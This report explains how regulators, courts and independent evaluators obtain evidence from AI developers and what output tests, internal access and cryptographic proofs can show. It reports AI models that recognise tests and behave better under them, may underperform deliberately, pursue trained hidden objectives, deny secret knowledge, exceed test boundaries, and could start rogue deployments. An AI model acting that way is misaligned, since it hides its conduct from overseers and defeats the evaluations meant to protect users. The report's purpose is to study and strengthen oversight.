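# Outside checks on AI developers: how regulators, courts and independent auditors obtain evidence and impose consequences

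## What an outside body needs: access, powers and consequences

Outside checks on AI developers are the ways people outside an AI company find out what its systems do and hold the company accountable. Independent testers try out a model, often before its release. Regulators demand documents, and judges order companies to hand over records in lawsuits. All of them start at a disadvantage because the developer holds nearly all the evidence about its system. Its staff know what data went into the model, what the company's own tests found, which versions run only inside the company and what managers discussed before a release. Outsiders have the product and whatever the company chooses to publish.

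Companies' disclosures can be vague on basic points. OpenAI published a system card, the document a developer issues about a new model, for its o3 and o4-mini models. The card used a single sentence to list the sources of the training data as public information, information from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM, a university centre that assesses how much AI companies disclose, found in its *OpenAI Transparency Report* (2025) that it was unclear exactly how OpenAI acquired the data.

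Published test results have a similar weakness. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. They expect the gap between what companies and outsiders know to grow. A company may run its most dangerous systems only in-house, and has good reason not to publish details that would help criminals get round its safeguards. Newer models may also be harder to judge from their answers alone, since some could deliberately underperform in tests.

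### Where the authority comes from

An evaluator is an outside body that tests a model or reviews a company's evidence about risk. An auditor checks a company against stated criteria and gives an opinion. Both usually get access through a contract with the company. Brundage and colleagues report that companies typically negotiate these contracts one at a time and keep them confidential, and that companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

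OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with testers. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work product and the terms of the contract. OpenAI offers to pay all testers, though some decline, and promises that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a tester who wants to be invited back still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Financial auditing has had the same problem for decades. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients for their income.

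A government body, like a private tester, can depend on companies' consent to test their models. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies.

A regulator has only the powers that a statute grants it. The statute need not mention AI, or even audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the example of the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which does not mention audits. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, still investigates whether companies comply with it.

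A court acts when somebody brings a lawsuit. The judge can then compel evidence that no evaluator could demand, but only within the dispute. The US federal rules, reproduced in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* (Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2026), entitle each side to material that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the needs of the case and not legally privileged. A judge in a copyright case therefore has little reason to ask how a company tests whether its models help with biological weapons, even if the answer matters to the public.

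Brundage and colleagues argue that private auditors should do most of the inspecting, because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to match the industry's pace. Public authorities would accredit the auditors and punish them for negligent or misleading audits.

### Three kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access by what the inspector can reach.

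Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Any chatbot user has it. A tester can use it to find out whether a model will write working attack code when asked in a particular way, which the company's documents can't settle. Finding no such case proves much less, because a tester can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A tester also can't tell from outputs alone where a behaviour comes from. For example, a refusal by the model looks the same from outside as one by a separate filter placed in front of it.

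White-box access is the ability to inspect or run a model's internals, including its weights (the numbers fixed by training), its activations (the values it computes while handling an input) and its gradients (which show how small changes would alter the result). Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user. An auditor who sees only outputs can test whether a model changes its answers for conservative and liberal users by comparing many pairs of conversations and looking for a slant. An auditor with white-box access can train a simple classifier to predict the user's declared politics from the activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not carry that information forward at all, which is stronger evidence against sycophancy than any number of even-handed answers. White-box access also permits fine-tuning,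 a short round of further training, which can bring back harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove. Casper and colleagues survey experiments in which attacks that use the internals found failures that searches through outputs would probably have missed.

Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and gives the tester a partial view of the model's internals. For example, a company might let the tester see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word.

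Outside-the-box access is access to what surrounds the model: training data, code, documents, logs, internal test results and staff. Did the company train on a certain copyrighted book? The weights contain no list of what went into them, so the reliable place to look is the training data. Did managers know of a danger before release? That is a matter for internal reports and for the people who wrote them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide a company's information into four sorts, and although they write about a company's own auditors, the division serves outsiders just as well:

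- structural information, such as safety policies and organisation charts
- procedural information, such as internal reports and system documentation
- operational information, such as staff interviews and incident records
- technical information, such as logs, code and model evaluations

A company can hand over a policy quickly and at little risk, but an outside body needs the incident records and logs to check whether anybody followed it.

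How much of this an inspection needs is disputed. Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. They argue that a system's response to a query is definitely attributable to that system, while other evidence is less conclusive. The same test also works on different systems, costs relatively little to repeat and exposes no proprietary code. They think full access to the process of building a model is often unnecessary, but concede that black-box audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice. They propose treating an audit like a statistical test with a legal presumption built in. The first step is to decide what to presume about the company and who has to disprove it, and the second is to work out how much further evidence the test requires.

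The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. An agency checking a hundred hiring tools for bias against a fixed threshold can learn a good deal from their outputs. An inspector looking for a hazard nobody has yet described needs access to the system's internals, and a prosecutor investigating what executives knew needs the company's documents.

Outside evaluators also need enough time with a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as a dimension of access, separate from access to the model and information about it. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with four days of deep access may learn less than one with two months of shallow access, because good tests take time to design, debug and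 rerun.

### From a piece of evidence to a consequence

To hold an AI developer to account, an outside body must know that evidence exists, prevent its deletion, obtain it, check it, be free to use it, and have the power to impose consequences based on it. If any one of these is missing, the matter can end there.

An outside body can't request a test report it doesn't know about. Under the federal rules, a request for documents must describe each item or category "with reasonable particularity". Each side must identify documents and witnesses without being asked, but only those it may use to support its own case, so it need not identify damaging ones until the other side asks. Written questions, which the recipient must answer under oath, help the other side find them. The rule on privilege also helps, because a party that withholds a document as privileged must say so and describe it well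 enough for the other side to assess the claim. An evaluator has no equivalent rights to information unless its contract provides them.

Evidence also has to be preserved, because companies delete chat logs and old model versions in the ordinary course of business. A court can issue a preservation order, which forbids deleting material that may be evidence. Even without one, a party to a US federal case may face penalties if it fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic records it should have kept, and the lost records can't be restored or replaced. If the party was careless, the judge can only order what is needed to repair the harm to the other side. If it meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the judge may presume that they were unfavourable to it, tell the jury to presume so, or decide the whole case against it.

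Outside bodies can compel evidence in four main ways. An information request is a regulator's written demand for documents or answers, and its force depends on what the statute lets the regulator do if a company refuses. U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms* defines a subpoena as a command, under a court's authority, to appear and testify; a variant requires the witness to bring documents. Many US agencies and state attorneys general can also issue subpoenas, and they ask a court to enforce them if the recipient resists. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence, through document requests, written questions and depositions (testimony under oath before the trial). An inspection lets the outside body examine evidence directly. In a federal lawsuit, a party can ask to copy, test or sample documents, data and objects, or to enter the other side's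 premises, and some statutes give regulators comparable rights.

Getting documents through a lawsuit takes time. A company normally has 30 days to respond to a document request in a federal case, and it can object. The other side must then try to settle the disagreement before asking the judge to order the company to comply. The plaintiff in a civil case generally bears the burden of proof and is also likely to have less of the evidence.

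Files given to an outside body may be incomplete or not genuine. In a lawsuit, the lawyer who signs a party's initial disclosures certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that they are complete and correct, and faces sanctions if the certification was improper. The party must correct the disclosures if it later learns of a material error. When one side asks a judge to compel an answer, the judge must treat an evasive or incomplete answer as a failure to answer. A party can also ask its opponent to admit in writing that a document is genuine. Evaluators, by contrast, have to build their own checks, for example by rerunning a sample of the company's tests. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and at the lowest level the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value.

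An outside body that has good evidence may not be free to share it. In court, a judge can guard trade secrets with a protective order, which limits who may see evidence produced in a case and how they may use it. The evidence can then decide the case even though the public sees little of it. Evaluators are limited by their contracts. Some contracts require the company's approval before publication, as OpenAI's does, and others give the company a redaction right, which lets it remove information from the report first. OpenAI's published terms allow disclosures required by law or court order, provided the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. A court can therefore obtain findings even when the evaluator may not publish them.

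What remains is the consequence itself, and here the outside bodies differ most:

- A fine is a sum that a company pays to the state for breaking the law. The size varies enormously. In the comparison by Cen and Alur, severe violations of the EU's data protection law can cost up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, against $7,500 per intentional violation under California's consumer privacy law.
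- A licence suspension withdraws, for a time, an official permission that the company needs in order to operate. It is a quick and painful measure, but only where a licence exists, as it does for driverless taxis in California.
- An injunction is a court order that stops a party from doing something. A judge can issue a preliminary one while the facts are still in dispute.
- Damages are money that a losing defendant pays to the plaintiff, either to compensate for a loss or to punish.
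- A settlement ends a lawsuit by agreement, without a trial. It often involves a payment and, as U.S. Courts notes, usually no admission of fault.

Courts can also punish obstruction itself. If a company disobeys a discovery order, the judge may treat the disputed facts as proven, bar the company from contesting them, enter judgment against it or hold it in contempt. An evaluator or auditor has no such powers. It can only withhold its approval, publish its findings if the contract allows, or withdraw.

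### Why companies limit access

Companies have good reasons to limit inspectors' access, the most familiar being to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Even modest technical access can expose sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that the probabilities a model returns can reveal details of its size and design. Smaller companies may also lack the staff to supervise visitors safely.

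Security is a weightier concern, because a leak would harm others as well as the company. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and notes on how to defeat those safeguards would help criminals. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, recommended in 2025 that assessors receive "only the minimum information necessary" and show beforehand that they can protect it. Tests can also go wrong in other ways. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests run by two outside evaluators.

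Using conversations as evidence puts users' privacy at risk, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and families, and most of them have no part in the dispute. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. US courts also ordinarily protect documents that a party prepares for litigation, unless the other side shows a substantial need and has no reasonable substitute. A safety review that a company commissions because it expects a lawsuit may therefore be protected, but an engineer's routine report on the same fault generally would not be.

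Most of these concerns affect how an inspection should work more than whether it should happen. Casper and colleagues describe arrangements in which auditors run their tests on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room on the company's premises. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. They add that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Charnock and colleagues also think companies can probably manage the dangers, though they acknowledge that some privacy-preserving tools are still too slow or cumbersome to use reliably at scale.

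One risk on their list, damage to a company's reputation if worrying behaviour by its model became public, differs from the others because it is also much of the point of an outside check. Under a contract, the company may be the one to decide whether a passage is a trade secret or merely embarrassing, but in a lawsuit a judge can decide.

### Questions to ask of any case

Readers can compare cases as different as a voluntary safety review and a lawsuit over a death by asking four questions about each. The first is who chose the evidence, because a company that picks the documents can leave out the worst ones without saying anything false. The second is whether anybody could check the evidence by rerunning a test, questioning a witness under oath or comparing the company's copy with another. The third is what became public and who decided that. The fourth is what followed, which could be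 a changed product, a payment, a lost licence or nothing.

Major AI models come out roughly 110 days apart, according to Gomez et al. At that rate, six new ones are released during a two-year lawsuit.

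## What tests of a model's outputs can and cannot show

Testing a model through its outputs takes little more than an account and a list of questions, so journalists, academics and rival companies can do it without the developer's permission. One bad answer is enough to prove that a failure exists, but good answers don't prove that there are none. Testers can use probability theory to calculate how much the good answers do show.

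### How much a clean result proves

Suppose that a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and that a tester draws n questions at random from those uses. Each question gets an acceptable answer with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next, all n come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester wants the highest failure rate that could still plausibly produce a clean run. By convention, "plausibly" means a chance of at least 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

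p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The result is an upper bound with 95% confidence, meaning that if the true failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%.

If a model passes a thousand tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A service with ten million uses a day could still have about 30,000 failures daily. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses would happen about 100 times a day on that service, but a thousand tests would have a 99% chance of missing it.

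| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day the bound allows, in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

Testers can run 300,000 tests if each is a short question that a program can mark, but not if each is a task that keeps an AI agent busy for a day. The same arithmetic limits what an investigator can learn by reading a sample of transcripts after an incident, or what lawyers can learn by searching a sample of chat logs.

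The bound also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.6%. The bound applies to typical use, whereas an attacker looks for questions that make the model fail. Testers therefore also search for failures deliberately. This usually finds more failures per question than random sampling, but it doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the questions no longer represent that use.

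Casper and colleagues note that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The rule of three depends on two assumptions that are easy to overlook: that the tester and the users reached the same system, and that it behaves the same way for both.

### When another model answers

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download, in April 2025. The announcement cited a score of 1417, enough for second place, on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered an experimental chat version that differed from the model it released. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, complained that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised that version to appeal to human voters, and changed its rules. When the released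 version joined the leaderboard a few days later, it ranked 32nd.

The votes were good evidence about the experimental version but poor evidence about the one people could download. The sampling bound also applies only to the model that was tested. A thousand tests of one model without a failure would still leave a different model's failure rate anywhere from 0 to 100%. If even 5% of users' requests go to an untested model, the tester has to assume that all of them might fail, which raises the bound for the whole service from 0.3% to about 5.3%.

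Companies have a commercial reason to substitute a smaller model, since it costs less to run. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, give the example of a hosting service that quietly replaces an expensive model with a weaker one. Someone other than the developer may be responsible. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that switch models to save money and attackers who tamper with text on its way to the user. Smaller changes also matter, such as running the same model at lower numerical precision or with different hidden instructions.

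One way an outsider can try to detect a model substitution from the answers alone is to collect many answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets plausibly come from the same source. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites research in which such tests failed when 20% or less of the answers came from another model, a level at which the bound on the service's failure rate is useless.

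A checker who has the model's weights can do much better by rerunning individual requests. The same model may still give slightly different results on two runs because of harmless rounding differences in the hardware. Token-DiFR, a method designed by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, separates this noise from real divergence by comparing each piece of generated text with the predictions of a trusted reference copy. According to Song, methods from this work almost perfectly distinguish a model compressed to 4-bit precision from the original. Customers and evaluators of commercial models usually have no copy of the weights, so these methods don't help them.

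### Models that recognise tests

Even when testers have access to the right model, they may see unrepresentative behaviour if the model can tell a test from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in their 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge how likely each was to be a test. They scored the judgements by the chance that a randomly chosen test received a higher rating than a randomly chosen example of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. People and models did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on chats.

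Those models answered a direct question about tests, which doesn't show that they changed their behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, came closer to showing such a change. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user, and its rate of covert action in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning also mentioned more often that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model acted covertly less often if it took the situation for a test and more often if it didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests, but the experiment can't show how much.

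Suppose a model recognises a share r of tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. If its real failure rate is p, a tester sees failures at a rate of p(1 − r), so the sampling bound on p after n clean tests is about 3/(n(1 − r)). With a thousand clean tests, the bound rises from 0.3% to 3% if the model recognises 90% of tests, and to about 30% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises every test, there is no bound. The tester doesn't know r. More realistic tests lower it, and replaying real conversations would probably help most, but the developer holds those conversations.

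### Auditing a company that may change its answers

A company can also adjust its system in response to an audit. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the test cases can change the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Researchers who study algorithmic auditing have asked whether auditors can overcome this problem by choosing better questions.

Testing outputs can show almost exactly how a simple system behaves. For example, a bank might grant a loan to everyone above some income and refuse everyone below it. An auditor can ask whether the bank would lend to someone with an income in the middle of the range, then repeat the question at the middle of the half that must contain the cut-off, and so on. Twenty questions locate the cut-off to within a millionth of the range. If the bank has to stand by its answers and keep to a single cut-off, they determine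 how it must treat every other applicant, except those whose incomes fall within that last small interval.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues showed in 2024 that this advantage can vanish. *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* considers an auditor who wants to estimate a property of a whole system, such as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The company must stay consistent with the answers it gave in the audit but may otherwise change its model. If its models are flexible enough to fit any data, an answer about one applicant puts no constraint on the answer about another, however similar. They prove that in this case no strategy for choosing questions, even one that adapts to earlier answers, can beat random sampling.

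The theorem depends on three strong assumptions: the auditor sees only the model's answers, the company can switch freely to any model consistent with those answers, and the aim is to estimate an average. Real models can't fit everything, and retraining a large one takes time and money. The paper therefore also relates the difficulty of an audit to a model's capacity, roughly how well it can fit random labels. In its experiments, models with more capacity were harder to audit reliably. Large language models have very high capacity. The result doesn't rule out skilled testers finding a dangerous answer sooner than random testing would, because finding one failure is a different task from estimating a rate.

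An auditor can make tests harder for the company to recognize by running them through ordinary customer accounts. Access to logs or weights also gives the auditor evidence beyond the model's answers.

### What the internals and documents add

Casper and colleagues argue for that last remedy, partly because a system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased. They also describe attacks on a model's latent space, the internal values it computes between input and output. The tester disturbs those values directly, without having to find the words that would produce the disturbance. A model that holds up under a wide range of such disturbances has in effect passed tests on inputs that nobody has thought of. They describe the technique as young, and most of the evidence they cite for it comes from image models.

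Documents and data can reveal problems that output tests miss. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. No reasonable number of chatbot questions would have revealed it. An auditor who has the company's own test results can look for problems those tests did not cover. An auditor can also compare old and new versions of the weights to see whether a repair removed a fault or only hid it.

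Later experiments give the argument considerable support. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send inputs and read outputs, failed. However, a single team with only that limited access is a tiny sample, and the design doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

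Access to a model's internals also offers a way to deal with models that recognise tests. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated audit, the model's output included remarks that it might be in a test. Its researchers then suppressed internal patterns they associated with such suspicions and ran tests again, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent. A tester who sees only outputs can count the remarks but can't suppress the internal patterns to see how behaviour changes.

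Other results are less favourable to white-box methods. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also from 2025, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it, then compared techniques for extracting it. In most of their settings, the best technique needed no access to the models' internals. Casper and colleagues themselves report that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. Outsiders can sometimes get the benefits of white-box access this way, at least while open models are similar enough to closed ones.

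Cen and Alur would accept most of this, but they still want every auditor to have black-box access, because a query shows what the system itself does.

The proposal to treat audits as statistical tests also shows what the burden of proof requires of each side. Suppose a rule allows at most one failure in 1,000 uses, and an audit runs 3,000 random tests. If the law presumes that the system breaks the rule, the company can show otherwise at the usual 5% significance level only if there are no failures. If the law presumes compliance, the regulator needs at least seven failures to show a violation, because a system exactly at the limit would produce three on average and could easily produce five or six by chance. With one to six failures, whoever has the burden of proof loses, so for rare harms the presumption can matter more than the test results.

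A query shows what a system does only if the tester knows which system replied. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, writes that outside evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. White-box access doesn't solve this problem, because a company can show an inspector one set of weights and run another.

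### Proofs that tie an answer to a model

Cryptographers have been working on a solution that doesn't require the company to reveal its weights. First, the company computes a short code from the weights, called a commitment, and publishes it. If the company later changes the weights, they will detectably fail to match the commitment. A suitably designed commitment reveals nothing about the weights.

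The company then attaches a proof to an answer. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where y is the answer, W is the committed weights, x is the user's prompt, r is a random seed that the company did not choose, and F is the exact calculation that produces y from them. The company's computer records the intermediate numbers of the calculation and encodes them so that a false step anywhere changes much of the encoding. A verifier can then check a few unpredictable places and be almost certain to catch a false step. In a zero-knowledge proof, random masking also keeps the verifier from learning anything beyond whether the claim is true.

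*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, by Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, applied the idea to auditing in 2024 with a system called ZkAudit. A company commits to its training data and its weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask, for instance, whether a particular copyrighted work is in the data, and get a provably correct answer without seeing the data or the model. This would settle questions that output tests can't. But the demonstrations involved image classifiers and simple recommender systems, and large language models require far more computation. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts the time to prove a single fine-tuning step at two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself, and a full training run has many thousands of steps.

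Methods for proving that a particular model produced an answer have advanced faster than methods for proving how a model was trained. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed close to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, which they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. A company using FlashProve commits to its model's weights once, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Solberg's Sable, from the same month, involves different tradeoffs.

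| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Cost compared with ordinary use | about 72 times per GPU, 94 times at the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
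| What a proof covers | by default, one token | the whole reply |
| Hides the weights | yes | no |

The overhead ratios use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable has lower overhead. Sable's lack of secrecy seriously limits its use. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights, so for now the system suits open models. FlashProve does hide the weights, but Solberg notes that by default it checks only whether one token is the model's top choice. Chatbots normally pick at random among likely tokens, and FlashProve doesn't check that step. It also accepts a reply that somebody has cut short as if it were complete.

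Neither Sable nor FlashProve proves the calculation that commercial services normally perform. Those services use floating-point arithmetic, whose results can vary slightly with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Sable's version picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, and FlashProve's does so at roughly 91% to 93%. The proof would describe what customers receive only if the company served the whole-number version. Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to avoid this requirement by proving randomly chosen parts of the original calculation within a tolerance. At its default settings, it guarantees only that less than half of the computation was out of tolerance. For a small model, proving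 a full reply took about 100 times as long as generating it.

Proofs are too expensive for any company to prove every answer. Song suggests committing to all of them and proving 1%, which would roughly double the computing bill. The rule of three applies to random checks of this kind, and its assumptions are better met here. If an auditor picks 300 answers at random after the company has committed to them, and all 300 proofs hold up, at most about 1% of the answers came from another model, with 95% confidence. The statistical comparisons that Song cites failed to detect substitution when 20% of the answers came from another model.

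The result would help an evaluator only if the company also proved its answers during the evaluation, against the same commitment that it later uses for customers. The evaluator would also need to know what else shapes the model's answers. According to Song, FlashProve and its predecessors do not cover hidden instructions, so the same weights could behave differently for the public than for the tester. Song also cites work by Gong, Liu and Li showing that a valid proof does not guarantee that the company ran a model of the advertised capability. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve's developers don't promise that their paper, machine-checked protocol and running code all match.

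A valid proof also does not show whether an answer is safe or true. If a model recognises tests and answers carefully only during them, its careless answers to the public would still come with valid proofs, because its weights have not changed since the evaluation.

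## METR's reviews at Anthropic: wide access and redacted evidence

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about the models' dangers. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and asked people not to call the work an audit. Anthropic has since given METR access to far more of its records. METR can also publish its conclusions more freely, though often without the evidence for them.

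### Marking Anthropic's own arguments

Anthropic publishes risk reports on how dangerous it believes its models to be, and METR began by reviewing these. In the pilot report, from the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without its redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR still had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

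In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its staff read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, along with a draft of the review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

METR's May review was much more critical. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that neither Opus 4.6 nor any less capable Anthropic model posed more than a very small risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it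 is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Finally, Anthropic's argument covered only full automation. AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it, and METR thought this could add to the danger too.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied mainly on evidence from outside the company that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

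METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and collecting other evidence that could give earlier warning. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published two reviews, one of the original report and one that anticipated the changes.

Readers could check much less of the argument than METR could. METR noted that Anthropic had relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey, and had published only summaries of the results. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Anthropic also had a large say in what METR examined, because the review started from the argument Anthropic had chosen to make.

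### Four companies and a silent exit

METR ran a pilot project from 16 February to 16 March 2026 for which it chose its own question. It asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR published its report on the project, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in May.

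Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust against attempts to stop them. It expected the robustness that agents could plausibly achieve to increase substantially within months.

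METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public information could appear, METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made small edits in response to their comments. Under earlier agreements, METR had needed companies' approval for certain reports.

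METR was frank about the weaknesses of these terms:

- A company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions.
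- In some cases it withheld an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that was not particularly relevant to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies.

METR said its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this had influenced both the terms and its smaller decisions.

Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is good practice, but it means readers can't infer much from the absence of criticism. Suppose that half of all companies have some fault. If METR found and published every case, a company it didn't criticise would not have the fault. But suppose that half of the cases never reach the public, because a company redacts them or METR holds back. Out of 100 companies, 25 with the fault would go unmentioned, along with the 50 that don't have it. The chance that an uncriticised company has the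 fault would then be one third, compared with one half before any review.

METR's agreement to let companies leave silently adds to the problem. Readers know that four companies took part to the end, but they might never learn if a fifth had left.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, METR published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release (METR, 2026). METR had received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and had interviewed a member of the Anthropic team that follows AI's role in research. It also had ten business days to test the model with its reasoning visible. METR drafted the summary for Anthropic's system card, but Anthropic could still review and edit it before METR signed off on the final text.

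The terms changed in October, after Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment and signed the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), adds that six METR staff had company hardware and office space and could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. It also says that Anthropic had no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

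These six are embedded evaluators, outside evaluators who work inside the company with access close to that of an employee. Someone who works alongside the staff and can search the company's systems is much more likely to learn of an awkward test result than a visitor who can ask only about what a folder of documents contains or suggests. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Since it can't publish everything, it wants evaluators to see the sensitive material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

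Anthropic kept the right to redact any non-public information from the assessments that METR published in November. METR could reveal that Anthropic had used this right and say whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information.

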